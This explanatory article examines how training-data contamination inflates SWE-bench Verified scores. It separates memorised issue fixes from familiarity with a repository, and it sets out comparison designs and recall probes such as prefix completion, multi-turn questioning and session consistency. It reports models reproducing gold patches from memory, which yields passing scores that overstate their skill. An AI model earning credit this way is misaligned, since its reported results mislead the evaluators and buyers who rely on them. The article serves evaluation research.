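# Memorised issues or familiar repositories: telling the two apart in SWE-bench-style coding evaluations

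## SWE-bench and two ways that training data can raise a score

SWE-bench is a benchmark for large language models that write software. Each task gives a model a bug report or feature request from a real open-source project, along with the project's code, which the model must change to resolve the request. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects. The best model in their main results, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By 2026 the leading models were solving more than 95% of a 500-task subset of the benchmark.

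It is hard to say how much of that rise reflects better programming, because the projects are public and language models train on public code. A model's training data may include the bug it has to fix, along with the fix. Or the data may not include that bug but contain enough about the project that the model does better there than it would on an unfamiliar one.

### How a task comes about

Each of the 12 projects has a repository on GitHub, a website that hosts software. The repository holds the project's code and the history of every change to it. Users report problems there by opening an issue. A contributor with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it.

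Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from pull requests that maintainers had already merged. They gathered about 93,000 pull requests from the repositories behind some of the most downloaded Python packages, and kept the 11,407 that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept the 2,294 candidates that installed successfully and had at least one test go from failing to passing.

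For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the repository as it stood just before the fix. The average repository has 438,000 lines. The model does not see the contributor's changes, which the researchers split in two. The changes to the program form the gold patch, the human-written reference solution (a patch is a file that lists which lines to add and remove). The researchers use the changes to the test files in grading.

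Grading uses two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check that the problem is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the gold patch, so they check that a model's patch hasn't broken anything else. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A model resolves a task only if its patch passes all of them, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

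The grade depends only on how the finished code behaves, so the model's patch need not resemble the gold patch. This is sensible because most bugs have more than one good repair, but it means that a patch the model remembered earns the same mark as one it worked out. Passing is also a lower bar than acceptance by a project, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports, based on reviews by four maintainers of three of these repositories.

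Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after finding that some of the original tasks were impossible to complete. It consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks from the same 12 repositories. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, with three of them reviewing each one for a clear issue text and suitable tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks still contain errors.

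### How the fixes reach the training data

Developers train language models on very large collections of text and code. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) point out in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that GitHub repositories feature prominently in the training data of the LLaMA, PaLM and Codex model families. A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. The original SWE-bench tasks all predate the benchmark's publication in October 2023, so a model with a later cutoff could have trained on all of them.

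The choice of repositories makes this more likely. Jimenez and colleagues wanted popular projects because those tend to have good tests and clear guidelines for contributors, but they are also the projects that people copy, quote and write tutorials about. Fixes also appear outside their pull requests. Release notes describe them, the manual changes to match, and every later version of the program contains the corrected lines. The benchmark's own data file, which pairs each issue with its gold patch, has also been free to download since 2023.

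Contamination means that benchmark issues or fixes were in the training data, whether or not the model can recall them. It does not always lead to memorisation, since a model can reproduce only part of what it trained on. Memorising a fix also does not raise the score if the model would have repaired the bug anyway. On a harder bug, vague recall of which function changed might be enough to turn a failure into a pass. Proof that a benchmark is contaminated therefore does not show how many points, if any, the contamination added.

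Jimenez and colleagues looked for such a gain in 2023 and did not find one. They gave models the files that needed editing and compared results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, while ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.49% and 0.77%. GPT-4 resolved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but the researchers had run it on only a quarter of the benchmark. They concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by writing out a more recent version of the repository. That conclusion was fair for those models, but with resolve rates this low, the comparison could have detected only a large effect, and we can infer little from it about models that resolve nearly every task.

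Remembering a fix from training is also different from looking it up during the test. A repository's stored history can include the later commits that fixed the bug, and a model with internet access could find the pull request. Epoch AI deletes the history that follows each issue and blocks network access. These precautions prevent lookup, but they don't stop a model from recalling a fix it learned in training.

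### Instance-specific memorisation and repository-level bias

Liang and colleagues proposed the distinction between memorised issues and familiar repositories, then tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions that leave out most or all of the code.

Instance-specific memorisation occurs when a model recalls a particular benchmark issue or its fix from training. This raises the model's score on that issue but not on others. For example, remembering the fix for one bug in Django, a framework for building websites, does not help with a Django bug that nobody has reported yet.

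Repository-level bias occurs when a model does better on any issue from a repository it knows from training, including issues it has never seen. Liang and colleagues call this "repository-bias memorization", but "repository-level bias" is clearer because the model need not have memorised any issue. It may know which file handles what, which helper functions exist, and how the maintainers name things and write tests. A programmer new to the project would have to learn all this while working on it.

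Knowing a codebase is part of being good at working on it, and somebody who wants help with Django should be glad that a model knows Django. Liang and colleagues grant that such knowledge is valuable, but object that it is spread unevenly across repositories. If a benchmark draws mostly on repositories that models know exceptionally well, its scores will overstate how well the same models do on other code. This objection has some force for SWE-bench, because two projects supply more than half of its 2,294 tasks. Django supplies 850, and SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, supplies 386.

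### One bug, three ways to fix it

A small task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how the two effects differ from each other and from ordinary programming. People usually call it issue 10297, but 10297 is the pull request's number, because Jimenez and colleagues labelled tasks by pull request.

The bug is in `RidgeClassifierCV`, a class that sorts data into categories with a linear model that penalises large weights. It chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several strengths and checking each on data left out of the fitting. The old manual page, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV*, described an attribute called `cv_values_` that would hold the results for every strength "if store_cv_values=True". But the class accepted only six arguments, and `store_cv_values` was not among them, so a user who followed the manual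 got an error. scikit-learn's *Release History* lists the fix under version 0.20.0, from September 2018, and the later manual page includes `store_cv_values=False` as a seventh argument.

A model can start with knowledge of the repository. The class is in `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, a path that Liang and colleagues use as an example of a correct answer in one of their tests. A model that already knows where the class is can skip the search, but it still has to work out what to change. The same knowledge would help it with any other bug in that version's ridge code.

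The model can also reproduce the accepted fix because it has seen it, even if it never read the issue or the pull request. For example, if it learned from later copies of scikit-learn that `RidgeClassifierCV` takes `store_cv_values`, it already knows the solution. This is instance-specific memorisation, although it resembles general familiarity with the library, because the model remembers the fix itself. One can check borderline cases by asking whether the same knowledge would help with a bug that nobody had yet fixed.

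A model can also derive the change from the code. A closely related class, `RidgeCV`, already had the missing option, as scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeCV* shows. A programmer with no familiarity with the repository and no memory of the fix could open the file, notice that one class has the option and its neighbour lacks it, and add it.

Any test that creates the class with the new argument will fail on the old code and pass after each of these repairs. Reading the patch helps little, because a fix this short looks much the same whoever writes it. The documentation might offer a clue. The old page for `RidgeClassifierCV` gave two possible shapes for the stored results, as did the page for `RidgeCV`, but the later page for `RidgeClassifierCV` gives only one. A programmer who copied the `RidgeCV` description would probably have kept both, so a model that wrote only the later page's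 shape, without running the code to check, might be recalling the fix. This would be weak evidence, and few tasks offer even that much. The bug is also easy enough that a capable model might fix it every time without remembering it, in which case having seen the fix in training does not raise its score.

### Where scores stand at the end of 2026

The most recent broad ranking is Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, dated 1 September 2026. The company runs the models through the benchmark itself. Nearly all its results, including those below, come from the same minimal set-up, in which the model has only a command line.

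| Model | Resolve rate on all 500 tasks | Resolve rate on the 42 tasks rated at 1–4 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 26% |

Developers' own figures agree with Vals AI's: R&D World (2026) reports that Anthropic's June figures were 95.0% for Fable 5, the same as Vals AI measured, and 95.5% for Mythos 5. The scores are therefore reproducible, but this doesn't explain what produces them. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and will not add later models to its ranking. OpenAI had already stopped reporting Verified scores in February, calling the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

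The top scores are somewhat hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's error estimate. A model that scores 97% fails 15 of the 500 tasks. If 25 to 50 tasks contain errors, the model must be passing at least 10 of the faulty ones, and perhaps 35 or more. Recalling the accepted fix would explain this, as would guessing correctly what an ambiguous issue meant. Many of the errors may also be too mild to stop a competent solver.

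*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) observes that AI companies use coding scores to promote new models, and other companies use them to decide which tools to buy. A bank, for example, might want a model to maintain its private payment software, which no model has trained on. If Verified scores reflect coding skill, the bank can expect much of the model's performance to carry over to its own code, allowing for differences in language and difficulty. If repository-level bias raises the scores a lot, the model may do very well on next month's Django bugs but noticeably worse on the bank's code. If instance-specific memorisation raises them a lot, the model will have more trouble than its score suggests even with next month's Django bugs.

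## What each explanation predicts, and which comparisons tell them apart

Remembered fixes and familiarity with a repository can produce the same score on old bugs. Only familiarity should help with new bugs in the same repository, and neither should help with code the model has never seen. Testers can therefore tell the two apart by comparing scores on sets of issues that differ in what the model could have seen and in little else.

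### Memorisation as a difference between two trainings

The comparisons all approximate an experiment that almost nobody can run on a large model, which is to train it twice, with and without the item in question. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this idea to define memorisation for image classifiers. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended it to text and called it counterfactual memorisation:

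> memorisation of an item = expected score on the item after training with it − expected score on the item after training without it

The score is an expected one because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The models on both sides of the subtraction are trained on the same kind of data, so whatever they would learn about the item from everything else cancels, as *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, points out. If the score is the resolve rate, a bug that the model would have fixed without training on it has a memorisation value of zero.

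Leaving out one item at a time would take millions of training runs, so both teams trained many models on random parts of their data. Each item was in the training data of some models but not others, so the same set of models could be used to measure memorisation of every item. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each model a random 70% of the images. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. They measured accuracy as the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicted correctly. An unusual news item in capital letters had a memorisation value of 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A formulaic notice about stock options had a value of 0.04, because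 models trained without that notice had been trained on others almost identical to it.

Near-copies cause the same problem with code. Suppose somebody trained a model without the pull request that added `store_cv_values` to scikit-learn's `RidgeClassifierCV`, but kept later scikit-learn releases in the data. The model could still learn the new argument from those releases, and the experiment would show little memorisation. The training data therefore has to exclude later copies of the corrected code as well as the issue itself.

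To get from one issue to a whole repository, we can score the model on a different item from the one removed. Both teams call this influence. Zhang and colleagues found that a single training document usually had almost no influence on a new document, and that the exceptions were mostly near-copies, such as two websites carrying the same report about the Vatican. A single old Django commit probably does just as little for a new Django bug. Familiarity with Django would come from thousands of files, commits and discussions together, so the experiment has to remove them all at once:

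> instance effect = resolve rate on an old issue after training on everything − resolve rate on it after training without that issue and its fix
>
> repository effect = resolve rate on a new issue after training on everything − resolve rate on it after training without any of that repository

Both effects can improve a model's performance on an old issue. Removing the issue and its fix from the training data would eliminate the instance effect. Then removing the rest of the repository would eliminate the repository effect too. The remaining performance would come from the model's other training, and is the closest thing here to general coding skill.

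The models in Zhang and colleagues' study had about 112 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by current standards. *TRAP* shows that a single pair of models, trained in the same way on different random halves of the data, is enough for an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one. People who can only query a company's finished model can't do even one extra training run, so they have to keep the model fixed and vary the issues.

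### Five sets of issues

The five sets below differ in the age of their issues and in how much of their repositories was in the model's training data. The resolve rates are invented and all describe one imaginary model.

| Set | Issues | Repositories | Invented resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Published benchmark issues | The benchmark's own | 80% |
| B | Fresh issues | The benchmark's own | 68% |
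| C | Older issues | Others that the model saw in training | 72% |
| D | Fresh issues | The same other repositories as in C | 66% |
| E | Fresh issues | Held out of the training data | 58% |

An issue is fresh if it was both written and fixed after the tested model's training cutoff, so the same issue can be fresh for one model and old for the next. Jarmak (2026) makes the same point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and adds that the relevant date is when the material first became public, not when it was added to a benchmark. A stated cutoff may also be incomplete, because developers don't always say whether later tuning used newer data.

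Sets A and B come from the same repositories, so familiarity should help with both about equally. Only the benchmark issues in A could have been in the training data, because those in B are fresh. The score on A minus the score on B therefore estimates the instance effect, which is 12 points here.

Time is the main complication. Newer bugs may be harder, perhaps because contributors to a mature project fixed the easy ones years ago. The model's training data will also contain less about the newest version of the code, so repository knowledge can account for part of the score gap between older and newer tasks. Jarmak warns that a lower score on newer tasks may reflect unfamiliarity, greater difficulty or both.

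Sets C and D help with this, because they also compare old issues with fresh ones, but in repositories outside the benchmark. The imaginary model drops 6 points from C to D. If the benchmark's repositories would have shown the same drop had nobody ever made a benchmark from them, we can subtract it:

> (A − B) − (C − D) = (80 − 68) − (72 − 66) = 12 − 6 = 6 points

Economists call this a difference in differences. It removes the change over time that both groups share and leaves the 6 points specific to the benchmark's issues. It works best when C is about as old as A and D is about as recent as B.

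Some or all of the other 6 points may also come from memory, because models train on old issues from other public projects and may remember some of those fixes. The instance effect on the benchmark is 6 points if the drop from C to D comes entirely from newer bugs being harder, and 12 if it comes entirely from remembered fixes. The correction also won't remove the benefit of screening, which will look like memorisation unless the tester screens the other four sets as carefully as reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified.

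B minus D compares fresh issues in the benchmark's repositories with fresh issues elsewhere, so remembered fixes can't explain the difference. It estimates an advantage specific to the benchmark's repositories, which is 2 points here. The model may have this advantage because it has seen more copies of Django than of the other projects, or because Django's bugs are easier. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that about two-fifths of the variation in how long coding agents' pull requests take to resolve is due to differences between repositories. That figure measures time, not success, but it is a good reason to distrust a small gap between two groups of projects.

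D minus E, a gap of 8 points, estimates the effect of having seen a repository at all. Both sets use fresh issues from repositories outside the benchmark, but the model has seen the code before only in D.

The three gaps of 12, 2 and 8 points add up to the full 22-point difference between the published score and the score on unfamiliar code. Training data may not account for all of it. Jarmak points out that developers also tune their systems to public benchmarks by keeping the changes that raise the score and dropping the rest. This can happen without training on the answers. Tuning that suits particular tasks would add to the gap between A and B, and tuning that suits how these projects write issues and tests would add to the gap between B and D.

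### Why popular outside repositories are not enough

The easiest comparison is between benchmark issues (Set A) and old issues from other popular projects (Set C). The outside set used by Liang and colleagues is a version of Set C, because they took the earliest available issues from pandas and PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries.

In the invented example, A is 8 points above C, with 6 points from the extra instance effect on benchmark issues and 2 from the advantage in the benchmark's repositories. We can calculate this split only because we also have B and D. A second imaginary model has the same scores except on B, the fresh issues from the benchmark's repositories.

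| | A | B | C | D | E | A − C | (A − B) − (C − D) | B − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 68 | 72 | 66 | 58 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Second model | 80 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 58 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The second model drops 6 points from old issues to fresh ones in both groups of repositories, so nothing suggests that it remembers benchmark issues better than other old issues. Its whole 8-point lead on the benchmark comes from doing better in the benchmark's repositories. A tester who had only A and C would see the same 8-point gap for both models and couldn't tell them apart.

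Finding no gap between A and C wouldn't settle much either. A model that had memorised old pandas fixes as thoroughly as old Django fixes would score the same on both sets, and both scores would be too high.

Fresh issues from popular outside projects (Set D) solve the problem of remembered fixes, but the projects themselves are still familiar to the model, which people sometimes overlook. A repository is held out only if the model's training data did not include it, so being absent from SWE-bench is not enough. In the example, a tester who used D in place of E would estimate the model's score on unfamiliar code at 66% when it is 58%.

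*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two explanations. It describes its benchmark as testing agents in "large, unfamiliar codebases", but 98 of the 100 tasks are changes to public open-source projects. Engineers wrote all the tasks specially for the benchmark and the requested changes are new, so it guards well against remembered fixes. However, much of the surrounding code was probably in the models' training data, which puts the benchmark much closer to Set D than to Set E.

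We also can't measure the effect of memory by subtracting this benchmark's scores from those on SWE-bench Verified. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 67.3%, while Claude Opus 5 reached 97% on Verified. But Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models find hard, their typical reference solution changes 471 lines, and they give partial credit. The 30-point difference would reflect all of this as well as any effect of memory.

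Comparing the benchmark's repositories with one another has a similar limit. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to choose which code to show a model, used GitHub stars as a rough measure of how much a project appears in training data. The effect it studied was hardly related to popularity across the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. But the paper cautions that these are all popular public Python projects, so the check can't rule out a level of exposure that they all share. Detecting a benefit common to all code in the training data requires a comparison with code outside it.

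Private code is the most obvious source. Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024), in *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*, compared open-source code with Microsoft code that had never been public, and checked by hand that none of the Microsoft files were open source. They tested OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation on tasks much smaller than fixing an issue, such as completing a line or summarising a function. The models did about as well on private C# code as on open-source C# code, but significantly worse on private C++ code. The researchers traced the difference to identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions.

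So how much unfamiliar code lowers a model's score may vary a lot between languages, and a single held-out project won't give a reliable estimate. Companies may also have their own libraries and naming rules, in which case the gap between D and E will include the effect of the code being unusual as well as of the model not having seen it. To measure only the effect of not having seen the code, a tester needs held-out repositories that otherwise resemble the public ones.

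### What each pattern of scores would support

In this table, "high" means close to the published benchmark score, and "low" means well below it. How large a gap must be to count depends on sample size, which a later section discusses.

| Pattern | Claim it would support | Claim it would defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Only A (benchmark issues) is high | The model can produce passing patches for these issues | It has the same skill on new issues in these repositories |
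| A and B (old and fresh issues in the benchmark's repositories) are high | It is skilled at work on these repositories | It is equally skilled on popular open-source code in general |
| A to D (every set from repositories seen in training) are high | It is skilled at work on popular open-source code | It is equally skilled on unfamiliar code |
| All five are high and about equal | It is skilled at work on unfamiliar code too | Memory or familiarity adds much to its score |
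| All five fall by the same amount when the test changes | The new test is harder for every kind of issue | The change exposed remembered benchmark fixes |

The last row covers changes such as stricter grading or a shorter time limit. Suppose a tester adds stricter tests to the benchmark issues and the model's score drops by 10 points. If its scores on fresh issues and on held-out code also drop by 10 points with similarly stricter tests, the old tests probably accepted bad patches in all three sets. The published score would then be too high for a reason unrelated to training data. A tester who checked only the benchmark issues could mistake the drop for a sign that the model had memorised fixes.

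Even when all five scores are equal, the model may have trained on the benchmark. The training may not have raised its score noticeably, or something else may have hidden the gain, such as the fresh issues happening to be easier. Gains are especially hard to detect when scores are near 100%, because a model that would resolve 96% of the benchmark without remembering it can gain at most 4 points from remembering every fix. For the best current models, a comparison on easy issues will therefore show little difference, whatever they remember, so the tester needs issues hard enough that the model often fails on fresh ones.

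Most real results will fall between the rows. The imaginary model scores 58% on held-out repositories, so it has some skill on unfamiliar code, but the 22-point gap shows that its 80% score doesn't carry over in full.

### How good a model is, and which model is better

An inflated benchmark can still rank models correctly. Suppose a rival to the first imaginary model resolves 76% of the benchmark issues in Set A and 54% of the issues from held-out repositories in Set E. Both models lose 22 points, so the first is still better on unfamiliar code, although neither gets near its published score there. If the rival instead resolves 62% of the held-out issues, it is better on unfamiliar code, and the benchmark ranks the two models in the wrong order.

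A ranking therefore goes wrong only when models gain different amounts from what they have seen. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) presents a statistical test based on this kind of difference. It defines contamination by its effect on scores, whereas the previous section defined it by what was in the training data. The test uses reference models' scores on a benchmark and on a similar set of tasks to predict another model's benchmark score from its score on the similar tasks. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar tasks, so the test predicts 37% on the benchmark. The model actually scores 72%, which is 35 points higher than predicted.

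This test handles differences in difficulty well, because a harder set of tasks lowers the reference models' scores too. But if every model gained 10 points from knowing Django, the test would count those 10 points as normal. Dekoninck and colleagues accept that contaminated reference models make their test more conservative. That is tolerable for choosing between models, but estimating how often a model will succeed on private code requires results from held-out repositories.

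We can't correct a leaderboard by subtracting the same number of points from every model. Jarmak objects to this because the gap differs from model to model, and cites a comparison of 20 models on a question-answering benchmark in which some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on matched new ones. Far smaller differences would be enough to change the order at the top of SWE-bench Verified. In Vals AI's ranking, Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 by 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500. If Opus 5 had memorised four more useful fixes than DeepSeek, that would account for its lead.

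### Should knowledge of a repository count?

Almost everyone agrees that a remembered answer shouldn't count as coding skill. People agree less about whether the 2 points between B and D and the 8 points between D and E, which come from knowing the code, should count.

One argument for counting them is that this knowledge helps with new problems. Feldman and Zhang found evidence for this in image recognition. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had high memorisation values, and training without them lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when a random set of the same size was removed. Many of the memorised images were unusual and helped the model recognise similar images later. Codebases are also full of oddities, and a model that remembers one of Django's may need that knowledge to fix another bug.

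Some developers put repository knowledge into their systems on purpose. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to train a model on a particular codebase, at an estimated cost of about $1,300 for one repository, and presents it as an advantage for companies with private code. Other systems supply the knowledge during the task. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) describes an agent that can consult a project's past commits, which raised its success at finding the relevant code on SWE-bench Verified by 4.9 points, to 76.5%. It wouldn't be cheating for a programmer to read the project's history before starting work, as long as the history stopped before the fix.

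The argument against counting them comes from Liang and colleagues, who object that familiarity is uneven. Knowing Django's file layout doesn't help with a bank's private payment software. Jarmak adds that even a careful comparison of public and unseen tasks doesn't show how a model will perform on the reader's own repositories.

Dekoninck and colleagues take a position in between. They distinguish two ways a high score can fail to generalise. It may not carry over to new samples of the same kind, which resembles the gap between A and B, or it may not carry over to a different benchmark for the same task, which is closer to the gap between B and D. They consider the second "by far the least severe", because even small differences between benchmarks can affect performance.

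Much of this dispute goes away once people say which work they have in mind. The right test for a Django maintainer is fresh Django issues, while the right test for the bank is a set of held-out repositories. The model's knowledge of Django should count in full for the maintainer, but the extra points on familiar code are misleading for the bank. In the invented example, the maintainer should expect about 68% and the bank about 58%, rather than 80%, if their issues resemble those in the test.

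The bank's payment software might, however, be built with Django, and knowing how Django behaves would then help the model with private code it has never seen. A good Set E would capture this, because private and held-out projects use popular libraries too. The score on held-out repositories therefore includes the public knowledge that carries over, and the gap between D and E reflects only the knowledge that doesn't. A tester who avoided every project that used a well-known library would underestimate how well the model would perform for the bank.

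The bank could also pay to train a model on its own code, as Shen and colleagues propose. The bank's software would then no longer be held out, and the 58% might be too pessimistic. But the size of the benefit would depend on the bank's data and on how well the training worked, and the bank couldn't estimate it from the model's knowledge of Django.

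## Asking models to recall single benchmark issues

Checking whether a model remembers a single benchmark issue takes fewer tasks and runs than comparing whole sets of issues. Testers usually do this with a context-free probe, which is a question about an issue asked without the code needed to work out the answer. A model that answers correctly may be remembering its training data, but it may also have guessed, or the question may have given the answer away.

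### Completing code from the lines above it

Liang and colleagues used a method called prefix completion. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, they gave the model the lines of code before each place that the gold patch changes and had it continue the code. The model did not see the issue or learn where the bug was. They counted an issue as compromised if the model wrote the corrected lines exactly in at least one of those places.

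Exact-match rates for eight models from 2024 and 2025 ranged from 11.7% of issues (OpenAI's o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus). The rate rose with each Claude generation, from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that more capable models memorise more, but more capable models are also better at predicting code they have never seen. Because they ran this test only on Verified, their results can't separate the two explanations. Short changes are a particular problem, since a model can match a one-line fix with one good guess, and a patch that changes five places gives it five chances.

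Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such guesses succeed with ordinary text by asking OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to complete Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced 10-token endings from passages outside its training data about 24% as often as from passages it had trained on. Ten tokens is roughly one short line of code, and code is often more repetitive than an encyclopaedia.

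Their remedy is to run the same test on matched material that the model can't have seen. For SWE-bench, this could mean fresh issues from the same repositories with changes of similar length. Each issue gets a score, such as the probability that the model writes the corrected lines, and the tester calculates:

> p = (1 + number of fresh issues that score at least as high) ÷ (number of fresh issues + 1)

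If an old Django issue scores higher than each of 99 fresh ones, p is 0.01. With fewer than 19 fresh issues, p cannot reach 0.05. The guarantee also applies to one issue at a time, so a tester who checks all 500 Verified issues at the 0.05 level should expect up to 25 false alarms even if the model has memorised none of them.

Even a genuine match doesn't prove that the developer trained on the benchmark's own data file. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted the passages a model could complete from the training data, then trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted partial copies, this fell to about 1%. A model that completes a Django fix may likewise have learned it from a later release.

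None of the eight models that Liang and colleagues tested this way is current. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has more recent evidence from a different benchmark, in which models rebuild 186 public codebases from specifications. It measured the share of 12-token sequences in each model's code that also appear in the original. This share exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but never for eight other models. All the models had the same specifications, so those alone can't explain the difference. If recall of benchmark fixes varies as much between models, it could change their order on a leaderboard.

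### Questioning a model over several turns

A model may have memorised a fix but fail to reproduce it when asked only one preset question. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the February announcement in which OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, describes a method that uses repeated questioning. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each Verified task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, issue text, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer.

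Another model judged how much new information each answer contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed too much, and OpenAI reviewed the published examples by hand. All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks received each grade, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. OpenAI published one example for each model, and the examples differ in how much they prove.

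Gemini's answer is the hardest to explain without memory of the fix. According to OpenAI, Gemini received only the ID of django-11099, which contains a pull request number. It described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and gave the file, the line numbers and the corrected line. In the issue, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse had suggested replacing both the `^` and the `$` that mark the start and end of the permitted pattern. The accepted fix replaced only the `$`, as did Gemini's, so Gemini was not just repeating Grosse's suggestion.

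GPT-5.2's answer did not fully match the gold patch, although OpenAI described it as "the exact gold patch". The task was django-11451, which concerns an unnecessary database query when somebody logs in without a username. GPT-5 quoted a few words of the issue as a hint, and GPT-5.2 wrote a condition that makes the function stop early if the username or password is missing. The hint did not mention the password, which suggests that GPT-5.2 remembered the lines from the patch. But it seems not to have remembered where they went. It put them at the top of the function, whereas the gold patch puts them after the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's version could therefore turn away people who log in by email.

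GPT-5 described a change to astropy, an astronomy library, and asked for the exact code. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly quoted a comment and the four lines below it. However, the gold patch for this task, astropy-13236, does nothing but delete those lines. They were in the repository before the fix, so a model that had seen only the old file could have quoted them. The answer is good evidence that Claude knew the repository but weak evidence that it remembered the solution.

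Persistent questioning can also make a model appear to remember something it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues examined an earlier method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen quotation. The method made Llama 2 13B produce both a famous Wayne Gretzky line and a remark Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. GPT-5 had a similar advantage because it knew the gold patch and had 15 attempts. OpenAI's check for leaks reduces this risk, but running the whole procedure on fresh issues would show how often it gives a "strong" grade by mistake.

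OpenAI's test of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, comes closest to such a control. The same procedure found contamination there much less often and in milder forms, and no model produced a complete gold patch. This suggests the procedure doesn't find strong contamination everywhere. But a long patch is harder to reproduce in full, so the models may have seen more of Pro's fixes than they could repeat.

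OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement for Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. It estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, for example because the tests required things the instructions left out.

### Revealing an issue piece by piece

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts split each issue's description into pieces, from general to specific, and reveal them to the model over several rounds. The model started with the task's ID and a few pieces, and never saw the repository's files, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details they had not yet revealed. They sorted the results into four categories: no recall, names of affected files or functions, the logic of the repair,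 and actual patch lines or test details.

Every model evaluated, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, showed recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified issues and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

The 65% figure is a poor measure of instance-specific memorisation. It includes issues where the model named only the right file or function, which a model familiar with Django could often do from one sentence about a new bug. It also includes correct descriptions of the repair, which become easier to work out as the experts reveal more. Patch lines and test details are harder to infer, so the 18% figure, or about 90 issues, is better evidence, though some of those patches may still be short enough to guess. Chen and colleagues don't report running this test on fresh issues, although they used some when testing altered repositories. We therefore don't know how high either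 figure would be for issues the models couldn't have seen.

### Solving the same issue in separate sessions

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tests whether a model keeps giving the same answer, assuming that a model that remembers a fix will write it the same way each time, while one that works it out will vary. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of nine Verified issues, without the repository, five times each in separate sessions. Song set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, but small differences in how servers process requests still cause some variation.

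Song combined three measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

> contamination score = 0.5 × average similarity to the gold patch + 0.3 × similarity between attempts + 0.2 × (1 − variation in similarity to the gold patch)

An issue counted as contaminated if it scored 0.6 or more. Three issues did: django-11451 (1.000), django-11099 (0.956) and astropy-7606 (0.641). The other six scored between 0.368 and 0.529. On the three high-scoring issues, the model wrote no analysis and answered in about 6 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds for the rest.

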